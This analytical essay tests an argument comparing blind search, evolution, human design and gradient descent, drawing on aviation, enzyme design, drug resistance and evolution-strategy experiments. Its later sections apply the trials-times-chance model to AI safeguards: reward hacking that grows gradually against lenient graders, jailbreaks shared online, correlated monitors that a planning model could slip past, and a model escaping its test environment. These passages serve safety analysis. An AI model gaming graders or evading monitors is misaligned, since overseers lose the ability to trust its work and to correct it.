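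Engineers sometimes choose blind search deliberately. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, several readers argued that this is sensible when trials take little effort or when nobody understands the system well. NASA used blind search for its Space Technology 5 satellites, launched in 2006. A program varied the shape of a bent-wire antenna, tested each variant in a simulator, and kept the better ones. A pair of the resulting antennas was about 93% efficient, compared with 38% for a pair of the conventional design. Yudkowsky accepts that such programs do well on small problems, but says they fail on larger ones because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The antenna fits his view, since it was a single wire with a handful of bends. The trials took little effort because physicists had already worked out the simulator's equations.

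### What the Wright brothers relied on

People on both sides cite the Wright brothers, who made the first controlled, powered aeroplane flights in 1903. Yudkowsky claimed in 2008 that the brothers had calculated that their plane would fly before they flew it, and that their reasoning took no account of its similarity to a bird. Some of his critics reply that the brothers' main innovation was a method of control copied from birds. Others say that testing was decisive.

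There is some evidence for each account. The brothers estimated lift with the formula

L = k × S × V² × C,

where S is the area of the wing, V is its speed through the air, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for the pressure of air. Their glider of 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had expected. They built a small wind tunnel that autumn and tested about 200 model wings. They also concluded that the accepted value of k, 0.005, was too high, and that the true value was about 0.0033. The old value had exaggerated the lift of every wing by half. So the theory they inherited was wrong in an important respect, and they needed experiments to correct it.

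The Wright brothers then applied the corrected theory to propellers. They treated a propeller as a wing that moves in a circle and calculated its shape from their wind tunnel measurements, without making hundreds of propellers. In tests, modern replicas were around 75% efficient.

The argument that the Wright brothers learned from birds rests on how birds control their flight. In 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that buzzards seemed to regain their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and the brothers steered their gliders by twisting the wings. But Orville Wright wrote in 1941 that he could not think of anything they had first learned from birds. He compared learning from birds to learning a magic trick from a magician, because an observer sees how the trick works only after knowing what to look for. He was recalling events from four decades earlier, so Wilbur's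 letter is probably the better evidence. At the least, birds had shown that control by twisting was possible.

These accounts disagree about where the brothers' knowledge came from, but none of them describes a blind search. The brothers tested about 200 model wings and made several hundred glides, a tiny number of trials by evolution's standards. They needed so few because they learned something from each measurement about wings they had not made. But foresight based on the old value of k had led them to build a glider that barely flew, and they found the mistake only by testing.

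### Nature's examples, products and aims

Humans have copied nature in other cases too. Velcro imitates the hooks of plant burrs, and the artificial neural network started as a simplified model of the brain. This copying itself takes foresight, because the designer has to work out which features matter and omit the rest. But an inventor who has seen a bird knows that heavier-than-air flight is possible, while evolution had no example to work from. The speed of human invention is therefore less impressive where nature had already shown that a solution exists than it is for steam engines, radios and reactors, which had no natural model.

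Another objection is that evolution deserves the credit for everything humans make, because it made human brains. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay argued that if the snake gets no credit for its rattle, the engineer should get none for her brain. Evolution did produce foresight, but the third premise is about how foresight works once it exists. Yudkowsky notes that the gains from agriculture, science and computers came without any redesign of the brain. Selection for better brains can't explain why engineers could build a reactor in 1942 and not in 1642. The objection still matters for judging the total effect of a search, because a blind search that produces a planner indirectly causes what the planner does.

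Engineers also optimised for different things than evolution did. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that selection never optimised the brain for solving technical problems. The brain had to grow from an embryo, fit through the birth canal, run on limited energy and help its owner get along with other people. The essay places it on "a very local hilltop", meaning that it is better than its close variants but not necessarily better than very different designs. So a computer that beats a brain at arithmetic is outperforming it at a task evolution did not select for.

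Evolution did not select swifts to match the speed of the SR-71. A swift that flew at three times the speed of sound would leave no more offspring, and the effort would kill it. Some of human designers' largest advantages over evolution are therefore in abilities that evolution was not selecting for. The comparison is fairer for tasks where both were under pressure to produce good results, such as pumping blood or detecting faint light with little power. Biology tends to do better at those tasks.

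### Designing proteins

Enzymes let us compare human designers with evolution at something evolution already does. An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction, and nearly every process in a cell depends on one. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, so even a short chain of 100 has about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences, far too many for any search to try them all. Biochemists rate an enzyme by its catalytic efficiency, which combines how quickly it works with how readily it picks up its target molecule. A typical natural enzyme has an efficiency of about 100,000 per molar per second, and the best reach 100 million or more.

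Enzyme designers have long used the Kemp elimination as a test because it is a simple reaction for which no natural enzyme is known to have evolved. Listov and colleagues designed enzymes for it by computer, without rounds of random mutation (*Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, 2025). Their best initial design had a catalytic efficiency of 12,700 M⁻¹s⁻¹, making it about a hundred times more efficient than earlier computer designs. One further designed change raised this to more than 100,000 M⁻¹s⁻¹, and the enzyme converted about 30 molecules per second.

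Blind search had already produced a better enzyme for the same reaction. In 2013, Blomberg and colleagues reported an enzyme made by putting a weak computer design through 17 rounds of mutation and screening. It scored 230,000 for efficiency and converted about 700 molecules per second. Design has nearly caught up on efficiency, but the evolved enzyme works over twenty times faster. Design's advantage is that it needs far fewer trials.

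Other groups have reported similar progress. *Computational design of serine hydrolases* (Lauko and colleagues, 2025) describes designed enzymes that split esters, a kind of molecule. The best scored 220,000, and with a good computer method for choosing candidates, the team could find working enzymes by testing as few as 20. The test molecule splits easily, so many natural enzymes catalyse harder reactions. *Computational enzyme design by catalytic motif scaffolding* (Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes designed enzymes for two other reactions and reports activity that rivalled that of enzymes improved by laboratory evolution.

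But these designers relied heavily on what evolution had already found. Listov's team built the backbones of their enzymes from fragments of natural proteins. Lauko's team used RFdiffusion, an AI model that generates protein shapes and was trained on a public database of mostly natural structures. The dependence is even clearer in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (2025), by Hayes and colleagues. They trained a model, ESM3, on 2.78 billion natural proteins and used it to design a new fluorescent protein, which they found after testing roughly 200 candidates in two rounds. It shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. They estimate that natural evolution would take 500 million years to produce that much difference.

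The protein model ESM3 has foresight in the sense that it helps predict which proteins will work before anyone makes them. It can do this because evolution had already tried an enormous number of proteins, and the successful ones were available as training data. Gradient descent, which is itself blind, trained the model on them. Protein design is therefore good evidence that prediction can reduce the number of trials needed, but weak evidence that it could have replaced the trials that made the prediction possible.

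### How much of the two premises survives

The second premise holds in a narrower form. Within about two centuries, designers built machines that far exceed any organism in speed, range and signalling, and that do many jobs no organism does. Designers have not caught up with biology at making complicated things with few resources, or at repairing and copying them, and their machines usually need more energy than the body does for the same work.

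The third premise holds where the designer has a good model of the problem. Fermi could calculate the size of his pile, and the Wrights could calculate a propeller once they had corrected their figures for lift. With such a model, designers need only a few hundred trials, or even one, to reach designs that a blind search may never reach because the intermediate steps are useless or fatal. These models have usually come from experiments, other people's knowledge or evolution's own results. Where no good model exists, designers also have to try things and see what works, and they may do no better than a blind search whose trials take fewer resources.

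## Drug resistance as a test of blind search against designed defences

The argument's fourth premise is that whatever is better at building things is also better at getting past defences. Medicine tests this directly, because people plan the treatments and microbes evolve blindly. If foresight reliably beat blind search, drugs would keep working instead of losing their effect as microbes evolve resistance.

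### How soon resistance followed the drugs

Many drugs began to fail soon after their introduction. The US CDC's *Germs Develop Antibiotic Resistance* dates the release of penicillin to 1941 and the first resistant *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of wound infections, to 1942. Within six years of the drug's introduction, most samples of that species from British hospitals were resistant, according to Kennedy and Read (2017), in *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* Chemists then redesigned the penicillin molecule to withstand the enzyme that bacteria were using to destroy it. This produced methicillin, but reports of resistance to it began within a year, according to Project Syndicate's *Biology's Armaments Race*.

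Resistance took longer to develop with other drugs and in other bacteria. Gonorrhoea bacteria that destroy penicillin appeared only in 1976, and vancomycin, released in 1958, worked for about thirty years before resistance became a problem. The dates are rough, because some sources count the first resistant sample in a laboratory and others count the first patients whom the drug failed to cure.

In 2023, one in six laboratory-confirmed bacterial infections was resistant to antibiotic treatment, according to *WHO warns of widespread resistance to common antibiotics worldwide* (2025), a release from PAHO, the World Health Organization's (WHO) office for the Americas. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose for over 40% of the antibiotics that WHO monitored, by an average of 5–15% a year. The figures come from WHO's *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* (2025), which draws on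 more than 23 million confirmed cases. Laboratories tend to test patients who are very ill or whose first treatment has failed, so the resistant share of all infections is probably lower.

Penicillin is an imperfect test of the premise because a mould makes it and nobody designed it. Some bacteria already had an enzyme against it before any doctor used it. Trimethoprim and ciprofloxacin are better tests because chemists invented both. Bacteria have evolved resistance to them too, and one experiment recorded this on film.

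### Crossing a giant plate

For *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes* (2016), Baym, Lieberman and colleagues built a dish 120 centimetres long and 60 wide. They filled it with black jelly to make the white bacteria visible, and added a soft top layer for the bacteria to swim through. The two ends contained no drug, and the dose rose in four steps towards the middle. For trimethoprim, the steps were 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the dose that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing, and for ciprofloxacin they were 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000 times.

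The bacteria spread from the ends until the drug stopped them. Eventually a mutant that could tolerate the first dose crossed the line, and its descendants spread to the next dose, where the process repeated. The bacteria covered the strongest band after 10 days with trimethoprim and 12 days with ciprofloxacin. Mutants from the middle of the trimethoprim plate tolerated 10,000 times as much of the drug as their ancestors, and those from the ciprofloxacin plate tolerated 100,000 times as much. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a later experiment of the same kind, in which *E. coli* crossed five steps of ampicillin within nine days.

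In a second version of the plate, which is more informative about safeguards, Baym and colleagues put the drug-free region right next to a very high dose, 3,000 times the normal limit for trimethoprim or 2,000 times for ciprofloxacin. No lineage got across. Some partly resistant mutants appeared at the border, where the drug had seeped out, but they advanced no further. When the team added a band with a moderate dose in between, the bacteria crossed both doses, though a middle band that was too strong slowed them down. The bacteria needed a place where a half-resistant mutant had an advantage and could multiply. Without one, they faced a fitness valley that a plateful of bacteria was too few to cross.

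The search was wasteful even when it succeeded. Some of the most resistant mutants arose behind the advancing front, where they were trapped among relatives that had already used up the food. When the researchers moved several of these mutants ahead of the front, the mutants grew in doses that the front could not survive. A little foresight would have sped up the bacteria's advance, but they crossed the plate without it.

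### Few routes can be enough

High resistance often takes several mutations, and some help only in combination. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied an enzyme that breaks down penicillin and its relatives. Five mutations in its gene make it far better at protecting *E. coli* from cefotaxime, a newer drug of the same family. Bacteria could acquire the five mutations in 120 different orders. The team built all 32 combinations and measured the dose of cefotaxime needed to stop bacteria with each combination. The dose was 0.088 micrograms per millilitre with none of the mutations and 4,100 with all five.

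Selection can follow an order only if every step raises resistance, which is true of just 18 of the 120. The rest fail because four of the five mutations are useless or harmful in some combinations. For instance, one mutation makes the enzyme better at destroying cefotaxime but less stable, and raises the dose bacteria can withstand from 0.088 to 1.4. Another makes the enzyme more stable, and bacteria with both can withstand 32. But the stabilising mutation doesn't raise resistance by itself, so selection won't spread it if it comes first. Weinreich and colleagues calculated that half of all evolving populations would follow one of only four orders, or one of two if bigger improvements are more likely to spread.

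Even with only 18 of the 120 routes open, a population that kept improving would always arrive at the same enzyme, because every combination short of the best had at least one single mutation that improved it. The 18 routes therefore don't imply a 15% chance of success. The closed routes make evolution more predictable here but don't stop it.

The count also depends on which mutations, routes and steps are included. Weinreich and colleagues considered only these five mutations and this one drug, and left out genes that bacteria take from each other. *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability* (Roy 2009) reanalysed the same mutations and included routes that lose a mutation and regain it later. Only 27 of about 18 billion such routes increase resistance at every step, but allowing steps that leave resistance unchanged raises the number considerably.

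A much larger experiment suggests that blind search copes well even when it can get stuck. In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023), Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues varied nine DNA letters in the gene for the enzyme that trimethoprim attacks. They tested nearly all of the 262,144 (4⁹) possible versions by measuring how well bacteria with each one grew in the presence of the drug. They found 514 "peaks", versions better than every version one letter away, so a population that reaches one cannot improve by changing a single letter. Most of these peaks, 408, were worse than the ordinary gene.

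Yet in simulations, over 75% of populations reached one of the 74 high peaks. The poor peaks were easy to miss because a typical one could be reached by uphill steps from only 28 other versions, while a typical high peak could be reached from 69% of the versions in the main connected network. Only 21% of the shortest routes to a peak five letters away went uphill all the way, not much more than the 15% in the earlier experiment. But five changes can happen in 120 orders, so an average starting point at that distance would have about 25 such uphill routes.

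### Three drugs at once

HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, shows how designers can make a defence much harder for a blind search to beat. When the virus infects a cell, it copies its genes from RNA into DNA and makes about 3 × 10⁻⁵ errors per letter. Perelson and Ribeiro (2013), in *Modeling the within-host dynamics of HIV infection*, give this rate along with an estimate that about 10⁸ cells become infected each day in a patient with a long-standing infection. Suppose that one mutation is enough to defeat each drug. The number of new viruses per day with the right mutations is then:

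- for one drug, 10⁸ × 3 × 10⁻⁵ = 3,000;
- for two drugs, 10⁸ × (3 × 10⁻⁵)² = 0.09, or one every 11 days;
- for three drugs, 10⁸ × (3 × 10⁻⁵)³ = 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, or one in about 1,000 years.

The mutation rate somewhat overstates how often resistance mutations arise. Only about two-thirds of the errors swap one letter for another, and perhaps only one of the three letters a swap can produce gives resistance. If all three are equally likely, the rate of resistance mutations is two-ninths of 3 × 10⁻⁵, or about 6.7 × 10⁻⁶.

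| Mutations needed at once | Any error at each site | One particular letter at each site |
|---|---|---|
| One | 3,000 a day | 670 a day |
| Two | one every 11 days | one every 225 days |
| Three | one every 1,000 years | one every 90,000 years |

*Comparison of the Mechanisms of Drug Resistance* gives a lower error rate, about 10⁻⁵ per letter, and a production rate of up to 10¹⁰ viruses a day in an untreated patient. This calculation should count each infected cell as a trial, because the copying errors it includes happen when a virus infects a cell, and most viruses never do. Counting viruses instead would shorten the thousand-year wait to ten years.

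A more serious problem is that the calculation requires all three mutations to happen in the same round of copying. But a virus with one resistance mutation is only slightly less fit when no drug is present, so it can survive for some time and its descendants can pick up a second. *Optimal Timing and Duration of Induction Therapy for HIV-1 Infection* models this with deliberately cautious assumptions. Early in an infection, about one virus in a thousand has one resistance mutation, one in a million has two, and one in a billion has three. If the same shares apply to the 10⁸ cells newly infected each day, a virus with all three infects a cell every ten days. Under less cautious assumptions, such viruses usually don't exist before treatment starts. Either way, the thousand-year figure explains why three drugs are so much better than one, but it does not predict how long treatment will last.

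Several other things help the virus develop resistance. Two viruses with different mutations can infect the same cell and produce offspring with both mutations. Drugs may reach some tissues less well than others, and where only one of the three gets through, one mutation is enough. The same is true when a patient misses doses and one drug stays in the blood longer than the rest.

Doctors gave the first HIV drug, AZT, alone after its licensing in 1987, and *Running Loose or Getting Lost* describes how resistant strains kept it from improving patients' long-term outcomes. Resistant viruses were appearing every few minutes, probably even before the first pill, and the drug removed their competitors. By the time a second drug became available, nearly all the virus in such a patient could already resist the first, so it again needed only one mutation. Three drugs given in turn let the virus evolve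 resistance to each before the next arrived, whereas resistance to the same drugs given together was much harder to evolve because the virus had to resist all three at once. Patients have had effective combinations since about 1995, although resistance still makes treatment fail in some of them.

The standard explanation may be incomplete, though. According to *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV*, treatment often fails in patients whose virus has only one resistance mutation and is still vulnerable to the other two drugs. If one mutation can be enough for treatment to fail, combining drugs may work mainly by leaving far fewer viruses to mutate, and so fewer trials, rather than by making each trial less likely to succeed.

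### Why vaccines last longer

Vaccines also put pathogens under strong selection pressure, but most human vaccines still work decades after their introduction. Kennedy and Read attribute this to two differences between vaccines and drugs.

One difference between drugs and vaccines is timing. Doctors usually give a drug once a patient is ill, when the body already contains enormous numbers of bacteria or viruses. A vaccine prepares the immune system beforehand, so an infection never gets that large. In rodents, vaccination against tuberculosis reduced the peak number of bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Fewer microbes produce fewer mutants, and those mutants have less chance to infect someone else. The HIV drug AZT also works much better when used early. It reliably led to resistance when doctors gave it alone to patients with HIV, but it cut the risk of infection fivefold in health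 workers who took it just after exposure.

The other difference is that a drug typically blocks one step in one chemical process, while a vaccine teaches the immune system to attack many parts of a pathogen. After a tetanus booster, a person has around 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin, and the set differs from person to person. A mutant would need many changes at once to escape them all, and changes that worked in one person might not help in the next. The measles and polio vaccines have lasted even though both viruses can easily change enough to escape a single antibody in the laboratory.

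The vaccines that failed usually lacked one of these advantages. Vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, kept the birds healthy but didn't stop them from spreading the virus, which evolved to overcome two generations of vaccine. The hepatitis B vaccine depends almost entirely on a target only nine amino acids long, and any of several single mutations can alter it enough for the virus to escape. In farmed fish, the bacterium *Yersinia ruckeri* evolved to escape a vaccine with many targets, because a single mutation changed several of them at once.

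Kennedy and Read fitted this explanation to cases they already knew, which makes it less convincing than a successful prediction. The record also favours vaccines because it omits those that developers could not make. HIV varies so much that there is still no vaccine against it, and the influenza vaccine needs regular updates. Kennedy and Read (2020), in *Monitor for COVID-19 vaccine resistance evolution during clinical trials*, proposed using trial samples to estimate how easily the coronavirus would escape each vaccine. Most leading vaccines targeted a single viral protein, and within about a year of the first vaccinations, a variant that evaded many of the antibodies had spread around the world. The vaccines still gave good protection against severe illness.

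Smallpox is the clearest case of a defence that held. No strain that could spread between vaccinated people ever emerged, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The virus infected only humans, so it could not survive in another species, and the vaccine was a live related virus that provoked immune responses against many targets. Foresight explains only part of this success. People planned the campaign that tracked down the last outbreaks, but Edward Jenner introduced the vaccine in 1796 without knowing that viruses existed, and evolution had made the live virus he used. The immune system also finds good antibodies partly by blind search, since certain immune cells mutate their antibody genes and the cells whose antibodies bind best multiply.

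### Trials times chance per trial

All these cases fit a simple model. If an attacker makes N independent trials and each has a chance p of getting through, then

chance of at least one breach = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ N × p, when N × p is small.

If each trial has a one-in-a-million chance of breaching a defence, the chance of at least one breach is about 0.1% after a thousand trials and 63% after a million. Early treatment and vaccination reduce the number of trials, while combining drugs mainly reduces the chance that each trial succeeds.

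Suppose a breach takes three steps and a random trial has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting any given step right. If a blind search gains nothing until it has all three, the chances multiply, so p is one in a billion and the search needs about a billion trials. If each step brings some advantage that the search can keep, it needs only about a thousand trials per step, or about 3,000 in total. The plate with a moderate middle band was like the second case, and the plate without one was closer to the first.

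A planner who knows which three steps are necessary avoids the multiplication by taking them together on the first attempt. Even a planner with only an 80% chance of being right about each step will succeed about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Weinreich and colleagues did something like this when they built the enzyme directly with all five mutations, but they knew which five to combine because evolution had already found them.

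So the fourth premise is false as a general rule. If a defence can be beaten by a single change, or by a series of changes that each help the attacker, a blind search with enough trials will beat it, however clever the designer was. The premise is more plausible for defences that fail only when several changes occur together. A blind search may need more trials than it will ever get to beat these defences, while a planner may need just a few.

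The formula also assumes that trials are independent, but a planner's attempts are not. If the planner misunderstands the defence, every attempt may fail for the same reason.

### How far the model carries over to AI safeguards

Drug resistance spreads because bacteria that survive a drug pass their resistance to their descendants. An AI model that evades a monitor does not reproduce, so applying the comparison to AI requires specifying what counts as a trial and how a partial success carries over to the next one.

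Training is the closest match. Each scored attempt is a trial, and a partial success can be the starting point for a better one. Reward hacking can therefore develop gradually if the grader scores slightly dishonest work slightly higher, much as the bacteria developed resistance by way of the middle band. A grader removes this intermediate step if it can detect such work and gives it no credit.

At run time, a model that makes a million separate attempts keeps nothing from one to the next unless it can save notes or message other copies. People can also carry successes over, because users who find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training) often post it online for others to copy and improve. This is somewhat like bacteria sharing resistance genes.

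Some of the differences favour the developer. A new antibiotic takes many years to reach patients, but a developer can replace a faulty grader or close a network connection within a day of noticing the problem. Other differences make AI safeguards harder to rely on. A single resistant bacterium does no harm until it has multiplied, but a single AI model that gets out of its test environment might do serious damage straight away, so some safeguards need to hold every time, even over a very large number of trials.

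Developers also can't look up p. Biologists have measured how often HIV miscopies a letter, but a safeguard has no fixed error rate, so developers have to estimate one by attacking it themselves. If N test attacks all fail, they can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/N. A thousand failed attacks are compatible with a breach rate of 0.3%, or 3,000 breaches in a million such attacks. If the tests are easier than the real attacks, this limit doesn't apply to the real ones.

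The success of combined drugs suggests using several safeguards together. If three monitors each miss one bad action in a hundred and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss the same action only one time in a million. But three monitors built from the same model may well share a blind spot, so that one trick can defeat them all, just as one mutation in the fish bacterium altered several of the vaccine's targets. Even monitors with unrelated mistakes offer less protection against a model that plans, because if it knows how each one works, it can look for an action that all three will miss rather than relying on chance.

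## How gradient descent differs from natural selection

The fifth premise begins with the claim that training resembles evolution. If it does, evolution's successes and failures are evidence about what the training search can do to safeguards. The two are similar in that both make small changes to what already exists and move towards whatever is better now. Neither favours a change that is worse now because it would lead to a gain later, so a fitness valley can delay either one.

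*Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, an online debate, lists further parallels. A species that adapts to one niche may do badly outside it, and a network that fits its training examples too closely does badly on new ones. Species in a new environment lose structures they no longer need, as cave fish lost their eyes, and a network that learns a new task often loses skills from an old one. One participant objects that anyone can find such parallels after the fact, and that the brain has been a better guide. Engineers took ideas from the brain for image-recognition networks, but the participant knew of no advance that came from studying evolution. The criticism is fair because the list compares only results, but several mathematical proofs directly compare the processes behind them.

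### When the two searches follow the same path

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a very simple blind search follows the same path as gradient descent on average. Their search adds a small random number to every weight of a network at once. If the error L falls or stays the same, the search keeps the change. If the error rises by ΔL, the search keeps the change with probability e^(−βΔL), where a larger β makes it stricter. Random changes are as likely to point uphill as downhill, so they would cancel out if the search kept them all. Because it throws away some of the uphill ones, the weights drift downhill:

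average change in w per trial = −(βσ²/2) · ∂L/∂w.

Here σ is the typical size of the random numbers. This is the gradient descent rule with step size βσ²/2. If the search rejects every change that raises the error, it still drifts straight downhill on average, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the result on networks with 90 and 7,489 weights, which learned to reproduce a sine wave. Single runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, but the average of many runs (1,000 for the smaller network and 100 for the larger one) stayed close to it.

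A similar proof covers a simplified model of natural selection, in which a parent competes with one mutant offspring and the fitter one is more likely to survive. The model's genome is a list of continuous numbers instead of letters, mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, and the standard of fitness never changes. The proof extends to larger populations that mix their genes, but only if mutations do not affect each other's value, which rules out Yudkowsky's genes A and B. Real species don't meet these conditions. For example, a gazelle's fitness depends on how fast the cheetahs around it are, and the cheetahs are evolving too.

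These results also show less than the word "equivalence" suggests. A search limited to its immediate surroundings can compare directions only by their slope, so almost any unbiased search of this kind will follow the slope on average. The match also depends on small steps. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) calculates that the random change to each weight must shrink faster than 1/√d as the number of weights, d, grows. With larger steps, the two methods can behave differently. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) analyses a memory-saving search of this type and finds that it can move away from a point that is better than all its close neighbours, where gradient descent would settle.

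### Random steps and computed slopes

The proofs describe an average over many runs, so they don't show how much work a single run takes. A blind search has to try changes to find out which direction lowers the loss, while gradient descent computes that direction before it changes anything.

Suppose a blind search changes all d of a model's weights at random, so that its step is equally likely to point in any direction in d-dimensional space. Let θ be the angle between that step and the direction of steepest descent. The squared cosines of the step's angles with d perpendicular directions add up to 1, and each has the same average, so cos²θ averages 1/d and cos θ is typically about 1/√d in size. For a model with 7 billion weights, that is about 1/84,000. A random step one kilometre long would typically move the model about 12 millimetres up or down the slope.

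Gradient descent gets its direction from backpropagation, which works backwards through the network from the error to find the slope for every weight. Running the network forwards and then backpropagating takes about three times as much computation as running it forwards alone. For a network with 7 billion weights, measuring the same slopes by changing one weight at a time would take about 7 billion forward runs.

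On this evidence, gradient descent is far more capable than a blind search of the same size, and evolution's slowness is no reason to expect training to be slow to find a flaw in a safeguard. But recent experiments suggest that once a model works well, computing the direction of each change helps less than the arithmetic implies.

These experiments used evolution strategies, which make randomly altered copies of a model, score each copy, and move the weights towards the copies that did better. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied one to language models with up to 8 billion weights. They used it for fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a particular task. Each step used only 30 copies, whereas earlier researchers had used 10,000 or more for networks with no more than a few million weights. The task was an arithmetic puzzle called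 Countdown, in which a model might have to make 950 from the numbers 100, 50, 6 and 3. (One answer is 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.)

The evolution strategy raised the accuracy of one model with 3 billion weights from 10.0% to 60.5%. With the same number of scored attempts, GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same question, reached 32.5%. In most cases the evolution strategy matched reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many attempts.

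*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), a later comparison, did not find this advantage. The evolution strategy came within 3 to 4 percentage points of GRPO but did not beat it. The two studies may disagree because they implemented GRPO or chose its settings differently. Even coming this close to GRPO is surprising, given how badly random steps align with the slope.

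Using several copies improves the alignment somewhat. Each random change has one useful component, in the direction of improvement, and d − 1 useless ones. When the program weights N copies by their scores, the useful components add up, while the useless ones partly cancel and shrink by a factor of √N. The ratio of useless to useful movement is then about √(d/N), or about 15,000 for 7 billion weights and 30 copies. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026) reports the same figure and cites measurements in which the total drift of such models was within a few percent of that of a random walk.

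The models probably still work despite this because few directions affect their performance. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that, during fine-tuning, the error is sharply curved in only a few directions, so a model can drift a long way in the others without getting worse at the task, though it may get worse at other things. The same paper cites a study in which small models lost significantly more of their earlier abilities with an evolution strategy than with GRPO. *Hyper-ES* (2026) recommends restricting the search to a much smaller space that already contains useful directions.

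All the fine-tuning experiments started from models that gradient descent had already trained. Training a language model from scratch is much harder with blind search, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* reports success only with very large populations. Computing a gradient therefore helps enormously when training a model from scratch, but perhaps little when fine-tuning one. Developers usually do safety training during fine-tuning, and many graders operate at that stage too. Because blind search can do well at fine-tuning, the comparison with evolution is more useful for judging safeguards than one would expect from the figure of 1/√d.

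### Building learners and setting weights

Evolution shaped the brain's connections only indirectly, through genomes that build brains able to learn for themselves. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* estimates how much faster this learning is than evolution. (The "sharp left turn" is a predicted point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that kept it safe.) A brain that makes two updates per second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to update the genome once. Even if culture preserves only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it builds up knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does.

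Gradient descent changes a model's weights directly, and each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. Developers do sometimes search for better learning methods in an outer loop, somewhat as evolution did, but they use most of their computation to train one large model. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a 2017 method, used 10 to 40 times as much computation on its inner learners as on the outer search. Other researchers later removed nearly all of the inner learning and got about the same performance.

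A closer analogy would compare the genome to the training code, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the finished model. Evolution then corresponds to the developers' trial and error with code and settings. This counts against the fifth premise, which compares training to evolution alone. Fermi was 41 when he built his reactor, and his ability to plan it came from decades of learning. An AI model does most of its equivalent learning in training, before its weights are fixed. Some of the human designer's advantage over evolution therefore belongs to the training search rather than the running model, which weakens the case for treating the running model as the greater threat.

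One reply is that this match holds but is not reassuring. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear reactors without better brains or outside help, by producing ideas, throwing out the bad ones, and building on the rest. An AI system that could do the same after training would soon face situations that its developers had never tested. The strength of this reply depends partly on how much developers let a running model save notes and exchange messages.

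### A small genome and a large network

The human genome can hold about 750 megabytes of information. If nine-tenths of it does nothing useful and a tenth of the rest directs the wiring of the brain, the instructions for some 100 trillion connections take up 7.5 megabytes. The language model Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, over a thousand times as much as the whole genome.

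File size exaggerates how much a network has learned. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that language models can memorise about 3.6 bits per weight. They studied models much smaller than Llama, but at that rate Llama could hold about 1.5 trillion bits. Meta trained it in roughly a million steps, so each step could have added, on average, at most about a million bits. Yudkowsky's rough estimate for natural selection in mammals was one bit per generation.

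In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares draw a pessimistic conclusion from this difference. Our ancestors did better if other people thought them honest and friendly. Their genes could not encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the easiest way to make people seem like good friends was often to make them care about their friends. Gradient descent can encode a vast number of separate conversational patterns, so a model can learn to talk like a friend without acquiring anything like friendship.

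This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A small genome is not enough to produce kindness, since lions have one too and routinely kill other lions' cubs, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. The extra room in a network also helps developers, because a language model can describe in detail what they want, which gives training a concept to connect to the model's behaviour. A genome could hardly contain the idea of spreading one's genes, which people worked out only recently, so evolution produced substitutes such as hunger and lust. But a model can understand an aim without adopting it, just as it can predict what a drunk person will say without being drunk.

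Networks also have a limit on sequential computation that genomes lack. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Llama performs at most about 500 operations one after another for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces, though it does billions of calculations in parallel. To reason through more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A mutation can affect behaviour through a far longer chain of events, from the folding of a protein to the growth of a brain. Natural selection can also change how an organism develops, while gradient descent only adjusts numbers within a design that engineers have fixed.

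A network's large capacity makes training a greater threat to safeguards than evolution's record suggests, because one network can learn a separate trick for each quirk of a grader. Its limited depth reduces the threat, because it makes the network more likely to write out long plans as text, which a monitor may be able to read.

### Breeders and developers

Nobody supervised natural selection, whereas developers choose the training text, write the graders, examine the results, and change the training when they dislike what they see. In this respect, training is more like selective breeding. People turned wolves into dogs by controlling which animals bred and how they lived, and most dogs get on well with people. Breeding can also work quickly. In an experiment that began in Siberia in 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred farmed foxes for tameness, and by the 20th generation about a third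 of the pups were eager for human contact.

A developer has finer control than a breeder. The breeder must wait for useful variation to appear in a litter, while gradient descent adjusts every weight after each batch of examples. The developer can also save a copy of the model before a change and restore it if the change does harm.

But breeders can easily select for something they do not want. If a poultry farmer breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs, some of those hens may be doing well at their cage-mates' expense. William Muir, an American geneticist, reported in 1996 that he had instead selected whole cages of hens by their combined results. Within a few generations, annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68% to about 9%, and the hens laid more eggs. The birds had responded to selection all along, but breeders had been using the wrong criterion.

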